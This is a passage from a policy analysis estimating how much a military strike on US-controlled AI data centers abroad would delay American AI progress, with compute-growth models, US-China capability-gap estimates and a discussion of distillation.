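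Amazon's results also suggest that the loss was small. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew 28 percent in the first quarter, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. The strikes affected only the last month of that quarter, so the second quarter is a better check. AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter, even though it could not operate normally in either region and had suspended billing there.

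The refunds to customers allow a rough estimate of the two regions' size. Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article that puts them at a reported $150 million. AWS earned about $14 billion a month in the second quarter, so the refunds came to about 1 percent of a month's revenue. If they covered roughly one month's charges, the Emirates and Bahrain together brought in about 1 percent of AWS's revenue. A business growing 28 percent a year adds that much in two weeks. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, because nobody has published what period the refunds covered. It is also an estimate of revenue, and the two regions may have had an even smaller share of AWS's AI chips.

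Amazon kept expanding its AI business while the Gulf sites were down. In April it announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of its Trainium chips to train and run models, according to Fortune (2026). Five gigawatts is 25 times the power of the first stage of Stargate UAE, but the agreement is for future capacity, much of which may take years to build.

The war could have a larger effect on American AI through investment. Epoch AI estimated in April that Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and expected disruption to this funding to be the war's most important direct effect on the industry. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had reduced the oil income that funds these investments, and investors might also become more cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in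 available capital.

Epoch AI did not expect the war to be a huge problem for AI unless it escalated dramatically. Total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, funded mostly by large American technology companies' income and by borrowing. In March, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies. The main threat to their investment was lost oil revenue, which would have been a problem even if no drones had hit data centers.

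### How far the case applies to AI compute

The strikes tested premise 3, that other sites cannot take over the lost work, for ordinary cloud computing, and it was false for most customers. Amazon had spare servers in dozens of other places, and a delivery app like Careem needs relatively few. If Iran had destroyed a large AI cluster, many of its users might have waited far longer than Careem did for replacement capacity, because AI chips are much scarcer than ordinary servers.

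In other ways, a frontier developer would recover more easily than Amazon's Gulf customers. Those customers were many separate organizations, some of which had never made a remote backup. A developer has expert staff and only a few models to protect, and it already keeps copies of them at several sites.

A more serious limit of this evidence is that the loss was small, perhaps 1 percent of Amazon's cloud business. It is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer lost 10 or 15 percent of its compute. Amazon's other regions could absorb the Gulf's customers without noticeable strain, but spare capacity runs out as losses grow, and the March strikes don't show how large a loss would exhaust it.

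Nor do the strikes show what would follow an attack in peacetime, because the United States was already bombing Iran when they took place.

Nearly everything known about the damage and recovery comes from AWS's own notices. AWS declined to answer further questions, and it has an interest in reassuring its customers. Its admission that it permanently lost data is believable because it is embarrassing. Its statement that most customers had relocated makes the company look better, but EnterpriseAM's account of companies coming back online supports it.

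AI developers can probably learn the most from the failure of several zones at once. AWS had separated its zones to protect against fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two places on the same day. An enemy that can reach one data center in a region can usually reach the others too, so two AI clusters in the Gulf would be poor backups for each other in a war, even if they were far apart.

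## How many months of progress a given loss would cost

Premise 5 is that losing foreign-hosted compute would delay American developers by months. A simple calculation suggests that a strike destroying a tenth of US-controlled compute would set the total back about a month, and would probably delay better models by less. Longer delays are possible, but mainly if the attack also slows the purchase of new chips.

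### A model of the loss

Suppose American companies have *C* H100-equivalents on the day of the strike, and their total doubles every *d* months. Without the strike, they would have *C* · 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The strike destroys a fraction *f*, which leaves them with (1 − *f*) · *C*. How much later they reach a given total depends on what happens to deliveries of new chips.

Deliveries may continue unchanged, with chips meant for the destroyed sites going to other ones. The companies then stay short by the same number of chips, *f* · *C*, while their total keeps growing. After *t* months they have:

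*C* · 2^(*t*/*d*) − *f* · *C*

They are back at their old level, *C*, when growth has added as many chips as the strike destroyed. That happens when 2^(*t*/*d*) = 1 + *f*, or:

*t* = *d* · log₂(1 + *f*)

Here log₂(1 + *f*) is the number of doublings it takes to grow from 1 to 1 + *f*. The companies already had *C* on the day of the strike, so when they regain it they are *t* months behind schedule. After that the delay shrinks, because the fixed shortage becomes a smaller share of the growing total. At any time *t* after the strike, the delay is *d* · log₂(1 / (1 − *f* · 2^(−*t*/*d*))).

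The loss may instead be proportional, so that every later level is lower by *f*. This would happen if the destroyed sites had been due to receive a fraction *f* of all new chips, and nobody built elsewhere to make up for them. It would also happen if companies paid for new chips only with what their existing chips earn, since a company with 10 percent fewer chips would then buy 10 percent fewer. After *t* months the total is (1 − *f*) · *C* · 2^(*t*/*d*). To reach any given level, it has to grow by an extra factor of 1 / (1 − *f*), which takes this many months:

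*d* · log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

The time since the strike doesn't appear in this formula, so the delay never shrinks.

### How fast compute grows

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. That average includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew at roughly sixfold a year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in purchases. Since 2024 the additions have doubled every 9 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, so 9 months is a reasonable slower case for its doubling time. It is probably also closer to the present pace, since capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant, and it may only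 reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The table gives the delays for losses of 20, 10 and 5 percent. Twenty percent is the upper bound on the foreign-hosted share, 10 percent is close to the best guess of that share, and 5 percent is nearer to what an attack on one region might destroy.

| Share destroyed | Doubling time | Months to regain the old level, deliveries unchanged | Delay a year later, deliveries unchanged | Lasting delay, proportional loss |
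|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 months | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7 months | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 7 months | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 9 months | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 9 months | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 9 months | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Suppose a company's stock of chips doubles every 7 months, and a strike destroys 20 of its 100 chips. If deliveries are unchanged, the company has 308 chips a year later instead of 328. It would have reached 308 about 0.6 months earlier without the strike, so most of the original delay has gone, even though the company never replaced the 20 chips.

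Frontier developers have grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute doubled roughly every six months in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a proportional loss of 10 percent sets a developer back about 0.9 months. More recently, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### From compute to capability

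Better models depend on algorithms and data as well as compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. It also cites a 2024 study which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six each year.

Researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the result effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and doubles about every three months. Losing 10 percent of training compute then delays effective compute by about half a month, and losing 20 percent by about a month, if algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

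If algorithms improve faster than threefold a year, the delay is even smaller, but estimates of the pace vary widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose study of compute slowdowns is discussed below, estimated about 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared earlier frontier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10, but it calls this method quite unreliable because there are few models to compare.

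A more direct measure of the setback is how much worse the next model would be. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how the score rises with training compute, which works out to about 4.5 points per doubling. A model trained with 10 percent less compute would therefore score about 0.7 points lower, and one with 20 percent less about 1.5 points lower. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so these drops equal about 0.6 and 1.2 months of progress.

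Even the larger loss is smaller than some gaps between competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How much algorithms depend on compute

These estimates leave out the effect of lost compute on research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so with fewer chips they should find them more slowly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point about governments restricting compute, and the point applies equally to an attacker destroying it.

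*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most detailed study of what happens when compute grows more slowly. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to find that OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate.

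In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Because time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45 percent instead of 50.

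Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. One that succeeds 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

Those delays come from years of slower compute growth, so a strike that leaves deliveries unchanged should not be expected to cause them. Compute would actually grow faster in percentage terms after the strike, because the same deliveries would add to a smaller base. The study's comparison of models from the same family is more relevant to a one-off loss. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models trained with similar algorithms but different amounts of compute, time horizon rose with roughly the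 0.45 power of training compute. Ten percent less compute therefore shortens the time horizon by about 5 percent, so a model that would have managed ten-hour tasks would instead manage tasks of about nine and a half hours.

Compute alone also poorly explains the pace of progress since then. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning, but by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, while growth in chip sales slowed. Reasoning models use a lot of compute to run, so compute surely contributed, but the new method seems to account for much of the speedup.

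*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 88 percent of the algorithmic efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale, so much of what looks like steady invention may come from developers using ever more compute.

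Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, goes further and argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. His team tested several smaller improvements on a model with only 165 million weights. Three of them together matched the effect of 3.5 times more compute, whereas he credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. A commenter objects that the post's three largest advances, including the transformer, all first appeared in tiny experiments that would take about an hour on one H100. The objection is strong because an improvement can be most valuable at large scale and still be discoverable at small scale, if researchers can predict how its benefits will grow.

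It is also unclear how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from developers' spending on staff and compute. They found that researchers and chips replaced each other easily when they counted all research compute equally, but hardly at all when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models. The data aren't sufficient to determine which result is right. Most AI researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would limit progress if AI sped up their work. This favors the view that people can't easily replace chips.

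### Why the delay in compute is an upper limit

However this debate turns out, a one-off loss should not delay capability by more than it delays compute. With a doubling time of 7 months, companies that lose 10 percent of their chips have about as much compute as they had a month earlier. They still have today's algorithms, data and staff, so at worst they have to repeat a month of compute growth.

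This is true even in an extreme model in the appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, better algorithms increase capability only while a developer has enough compute to use them. Once compute is the limit, capability depends only on compute and is proportional to its square. Losing 10 percent of compute then reduces capability by 19 percent, but if compute reaches a certain level a month late, the corresponding capability also arrives a month late.

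The limit also holds when AI helps to develop its own successors. Using a survey figure that they consider too high, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by 9 percent. At that rate, a model that scores 0.7 points lower would make research about 6 percent less productive, further slowing the next model. The combined delay should still be no more than a month, because the developer would have gone through the same stage a month earlier with the same compute.

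A month's delay could set progress back further in future, though. At 14 points a year, it loses 1.2 points, but it would lose 2.3 if progress became twice as fast. By the same estimate, progress would start to accelerate without more compute or staff if each point raised research productivity by 15 percent. The authors think the current gain is below 15 percent but rising.

The argument assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate after the strike and that developers can use it smoothly. If the strike changes either of these, the delay can exceed the limit.

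### What could make the delay smaller

The *f* that matters for progress is the fraction of its research and training compute that a developer loses. If the developer absorbs some or all of the loss by cutting the compute that serves customers, *f* could be far smaller than the fraction of all its chips that the strike destroyed, or even zero.

Even if research does lose chips, a developer can give its most important training run all the compute it had planned. Suppose this run, the final one for its next model, uses 10 of every 100 research chips, about the share of spending OpenAI put into final runs in 2024, and the developer then loses 20. It can leave the final run's 10 chips alone and cut everything else from 90 chips to 70, or by 22 percent.

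The lost compute would come out of experiments. The commenter on Josephson's post expects algorithmic progress to slow to half its speed if researchers have a fifth as much compute. At that rate, a 22 percent cut would slow algorithmic progress by about 10 percent, or 1.2 months if the cut lasted a year. Algorithms account for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, assuming the fivefold and threefold rates above, so the overall delay would be about half a month. The commenter expects a larger effect once AI does all the research, because the researchers themselves would then need chips. The same cut would then set progress back by nearly a month. These are one person's guesses, but the effect would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

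Even without a strike, developers were likely to give training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this shift could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total compute grows more slowly. After a strike, developers would make some of this shift earlier than planned, leaving less of it to sustain later growth.

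Scarcity can also push researchers toward more efficient methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But such methods take time to develop, so DeepSeek's example is weak evidence of what an American developer could do in the month after an attack. Josephson also notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

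### What could make it larger

The model's smooth curves don't account for interruptions. If a strike destroyed a cluster in the middle of a developer's final training run, the developer could resume from a checkpoint, but it might first spend weeks freeing up another large cluster and getting the run to work there. If that took two months, the AI model would be two months late, a longer delay than most in the table. However, this would delay only one model from one company, and the largest runs appear to be in the United States.

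The shortage of chips makes every adjustment harder. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* says a serious shortage is likely soon, especially for AI agents that keep a lot of text in memory. It predicts that access to the best models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller ones. A developer that had already made these changes would have fewer chips serving customers that it could switch to research after an attack.

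Investors' expectations affect later chip purchases more than a few months of lost sales do, because AI developers fund much of their spending with outside investment, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

If $50 billion a year of Gulf money disappeared from the roughly $1 trillion in AI capital spending and nobody replaced it, companies would buy about 5 percent fewer chips. The delay would gradually grow to between 0.5 and 0.7 months, as in the table's proportional case. The effect might be more concentrated than this suggests, because in April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly planning to go public, and Epoch AI thought that many billions in Gulf funding could be at stake.

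Companies might also stop building abroad. If 10 percent of new chips had been going to foreign sites and those deliveries ended, the delay would persist at 1.1 to 1.4 months. In practice, companies would look for American sites instead. If existing buildings were full, some of the shortfall could persist for the two years or so it takes to build new ones.

The most damage would come if chips stopped arriving altogether, as they might in a war over Taiwan. Once the chips already delivered were running, each further month without new ones would add a month to the delay.

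### A pessimistic case

Suppose an attack frightens investors so badly that spending on chips stops growing for a year. Suppose also that compute had been doubling every 9 months, that the foreign sites did the same mix of work as the others, and that developers can't shift the loss onto customers.

A company with 100 chips today had about 40 a year ago, so it bought 60 in the past year. On the old trend it would buy 152 in the next. If it spends only as much as last year, it can buy the equivalent of about 90 of its present chips, because the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by 49 percent a year. It then ends the year with the equivalent of 190 chips instead of 252, a delay of 9 · log₂(252 / 190), or 3.7 months. If the strike also destroyed 10 of its original chips, it ends with 180 and the delay is 4.4 months.

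| Share destroyed | Delay after a year, spending as planned | Delay after a year, spending frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 3.7 months |
| 5% | 0.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 0.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 1.1 months | 5.1 months |

Most of the delay comes from the frozen spending, which sets progress back 3.7 months even if the attack destroys nothing. Destroying a fifth of all the chips adds only 1.4 months.

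The delay after the year-long freeze also depends on investors. If spending grew at its old rate from the frozen level, every later purchase would be smaller than planned, and the delay would keep rising toward about seven months, no matter how many chips the attack had destroyed. If spending instead returned to its original schedule, a company that had lost 10 percent of its compute would be only about 1.6 months behind by the end of the second year.

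The March 2026 strikes didn't frighten investors this much, but the destruction of a large AI cluster abroad might worry them more. The largest cloud companies are also less able to ignore investors than they once were, because capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in spending may not continue after 2026 in any case. If that growth stopped for other reasons, American developers would lose these months without an attack.

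## Whether a rival would gain from the delay

Premise 6 is that the attacker can use the months American developers lose. An American delay would let a rival that keeps working get closer, or pull ahead if it was already very close, but it wouldn't make any Chinese model arrive sooner. Only China's developers are near enough for this to matter, and even they would probably gain little. Their best models are about half a year behind, while the likely delay is only a month or so. They also rely partly on foreign data centers and American models, so some of the damage would reach them too.

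### The gap in compute

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. That matches the customs data, which put 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026) that the top five American developers will have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers.

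Destroying a tenth of American compute would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 7 to 1 to 6.3 to 1. If Chinese compute doubled every 7 to 9 months, as the world's has, China would need 20 to 25 months to match the present American total, and about a month less to match the total left after the strike. American compute would also be growing in the meantime.

China may not be able to grow that fast. Epoch AI estimates that without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from under 4 percent of Nvidia's to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Money is also a constraint, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

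Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and argues that safety rules reducing it by 1 or 2 percent would barely affect the race. A strike that destroyed 10 percent of American compute would do more harm, but would still leave the United States with a ninefold advantage.

*Why America Wins* argues that America's compute lead of about two years gives it a much shorter lead in models, because model progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and the United States and China both divide theirs among many companies and uses. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools much of its compute in a single national effort.

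Pooling chips could help China far more than a strike abroad would. A Chinese developer that went from 1 to 6 percent of world compute would get a sixfold increase that normally takes 18 to 23 months. Pooling wouldn't require an attack, though Beijing would have to take chips from companies that want them.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the best models range from a few weeks to about nine months, partly because they rely on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of capability *θ* should then get roughly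 this share of the questions right:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Fitting all the results together gives each model one number, even if different models were tested on different benchmarks.

The debate sharpened on July 16, 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of a program that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

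Kimi K3 did worse on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models.

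To measure Kimi K3's lag in months, scaling01 estimated how long ago American models had reached the same level. The lag was about a month and a half on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

China may need longer to catch up with today's American models. By scaling01's central projections, Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview 9 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. A strike wouldn't change this, because Mythos Preview already exists.

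The American lead over China has probably grown since July. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Washington think tank SCSP, gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 a score of 158. At the American pace of 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals about four months. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 166. If Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model, the lead was then about seven months.

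That fits the newest estimates. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and cites export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on the use of American models for training.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small gap in performance can still mean a long lag in time. Kimi K3's score of 158 points is also about 3 percent below Fable 5's 163.

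The table compares several estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI with American delays of one month and three months. One month is close to the best guess for the delay from losing a tenth of American compute. The table assumes that China doesn't slow down at all. Two of the estimates are older. One is Epoch AI's average for the years since 2023, with data through late 2025. The other is the gap that CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, measured for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

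| Estimate | American lead | Lead after a 1-month delay | Lead after a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.5 months | 0.5 | China ahead by 1.5 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | 3.4–4.3 | 1.4–2.3 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 6 | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | 8 months | 7 | 5 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | 6–9 months | 5–8 | 3–6 |

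Only on the narrowest estimate does a three-month delay put China ahead. A one-month delay never does.

China would also have trouble telling whether the attack had worked, because the American lead has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023 without any attack. By SCSP's approximate figures, the lead grew from 3 points in January 2025 to 9 that November, a change equivalent to about five months.

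Public scores also leave out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest ones when Kimi K3 appeared. If so, the American lead was longer than public scores indicated.

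### Chinese companies' own compute abroad

Chinese developers get around the chip shortage at home partly by renting chips in other countries. Export controls don't prevent this, because a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country can buy the chips and sell access to them as a cloud service, according to TechSpot. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way. More recently, both companies and Tencent reportedly used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, Malaysia and Japan, according to Asia Times' *US-China economic rivalry transforming into a battle for leverage*.

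How much compute China rents is uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. If China has 10 percent of the world's compute at home, a 60 percent increase would add 6 percentage points. If half of the rented compute is in third countries and the rest is in the United States, China would lose 0.3 of its 16 points, or 1.9 percent, in an attack that destroyed a tenth of all compute in third countries. If American companies control half the compute in those countries, they would lose 0.9 of their 81 points, or 1.1 percent. China would lose less compute than American companies, but a larger share of what it uses.

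A Chinese attack would presumably be more selective, because Beijing can find out where its own companies rent compute. The reported rentals are in East and Southeast Asia, so an attack in the Gulf might miss them. Even then, American companies that had lost capacity would look for replacements in places such as Malaysia and could outbid Chinese tenants.

Washington could also cut off the rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill discussed by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), would extend export controls to remote use of chips in foreign and American data centers. The more China depends on rented chips, the more it has to lose by giving Congress a reason to pass such a law.

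### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer can collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work.

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. According to SCSP's summary, the allegations cover at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, over about six weeks in spring 2026. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the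 companies it accuses.

If learning from American models matters as much to Chinese developers as American officials believe, slower American progress would slow China too. Let *s* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on having better American models to learn from. An American delay of *D* months would eventually delay China by *s* · *D* months, so the gap would close by only (1 − *s*) · *D* months. If *s* were a third, a month's American delay would bring China about 20 days closer. China would slow down later than the United States, because a developer half a year behind still has better American models to learn from.

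Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. SCSP, more cautiously, notes that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation. In scaling01's data, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. This is consistent with distillation, but also with the simpler explanation that following is easier than leading.

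The Chinese reply is that the US is treating a normal method as a crime. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and puts the American charge of intellectual property theft in quotation marks. Chinese officials made the same defense in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common, as SCSP agrees, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and evading limits on access. The dispute doesn't affect premise 6, since a Chinese model that learns from American ones depends on them either way.

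Chinese developers' dependence on American models may be shrinking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint effort against distillation, and bills targeting it are advancing in both houses of Congress. If these measures work, Chinese developers will be slower overall, but an American delay will hold them back less.

### When a short delay could matter

The argument for an attack is strongest if the race is close, because when the two sides are only a few weeks apart, even a one-month delay could change which is first. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. The same method shows no crossover on Epoch AI's index, which covers a wider range of abilities.

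Being first matters most if a capability gives its owner a lasting advantage, as hacking plausibly does. In the British and American tests, the best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A country that gets such a capability first can find and repair flaws in its own systems before an opponent can exploit them. If the repairs take six months, the lead has to be at least six months.

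A delay shorter than the lead could help China in this way. But the attacker would have to know roughly when the capability will arrive and how long the defenders need. The lead can change by several months in a year, so getting the timing right would be mostly luck.

Anthropic argues that whoever leads in 2028 will shape the rules for AI, and that the United States mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage. Anthropic would benefit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. Its argument is also about a lasting change of leader, which a month's delay is unlikely to cause.

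China could also gain customers without taking the lead. The House report found that low cost and near-frontier performance were already driving American companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If an attack led American developers to protect their research by raising prices or restricting users, more customers would switch, and some might not return. Those customers would still need chips to run the Chinese models, though, and chips would be scarcer.

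This commercial gain may suit China better than gaining a few weeks in the race for the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and government policy have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress.

### If AI speeds up its own development

The usual argument that a small lead could become decisive is that AI may help build its successors. A better model speeds up research, which brings the next model sooner, and so on. The country that is ahead when this begins could then pull away.

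Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path, one of them six months behind. The gap stays at six months, but each month brings more progress, so the gap in capability grows. According to scaling01, the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, models with a six-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. If Chinese models could do ten-hour tasks, American ones could do 28-hour tasks. A one-month American delay would reduce that to 24 hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, American models could do 80-hour tasks without the delay and 57-hour tasks with it.

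Acceleration increases the progress lost in each month of delay, but the United States stays ahead unless the delay is longer than its lead. If the country with more compute also accelerates faster, the American lead over China grows in months. An attack meant to decide the race would have to come while the lead was still small, before acceleration had widened it.

Evidence from 2026 that AI is accelerating AI development is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview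 published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts may be true. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if progress by older methods is getting harder. The situation could also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. The October account deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while the other comes from an executive, who has reasons to make the lab sound fast.

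Epoch AI's index supports the October account. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later, which is close to a steady gain of 14 points a year. Scores shift a little when Epoch AI adds tests, but not enough to hide a large acceleration. Progress on software tasks does look faster, since the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Reasoning models could explain much of that change without any help from AIs doing AI research.

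If acceleration comes, China could share in it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which speeds up experiments. But China has far fewer chips to run experiments on, and destroying a tenth of America's chips wouldn't give China any more.

### Attackers outside the race

Iran and Russia have no developer near the frontier, so neither could take the lead during an American delay. Either could run a Chinese open-weight model if it had enough chips, but the delay wouldn't make that model any better. An attack by Iran or Russia might help China slightly, but neither attacker has an obvious reason to risk American retaliation for China's benefit.

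Gaining time in the AI race therefore can't be a rival's main motive, though the rival could still attack to punish the United States or increase its losses in a war.

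## What an attack would provoke

Premise 7 is that the attacker would gain more than it would lose from the response. The gain is small, because destroying all American compute abroad would probably delay American developers by about a month, and only China is close enough behind them to use the delay. The loss depends on decisions that the American and host governments haven't made yet, but several plausible responses would set China's AI program back by much more than a month. Iran and Russia have no frontier program to lose, so they would weigh the response on other grounds.

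### How the United States and its partners might respond

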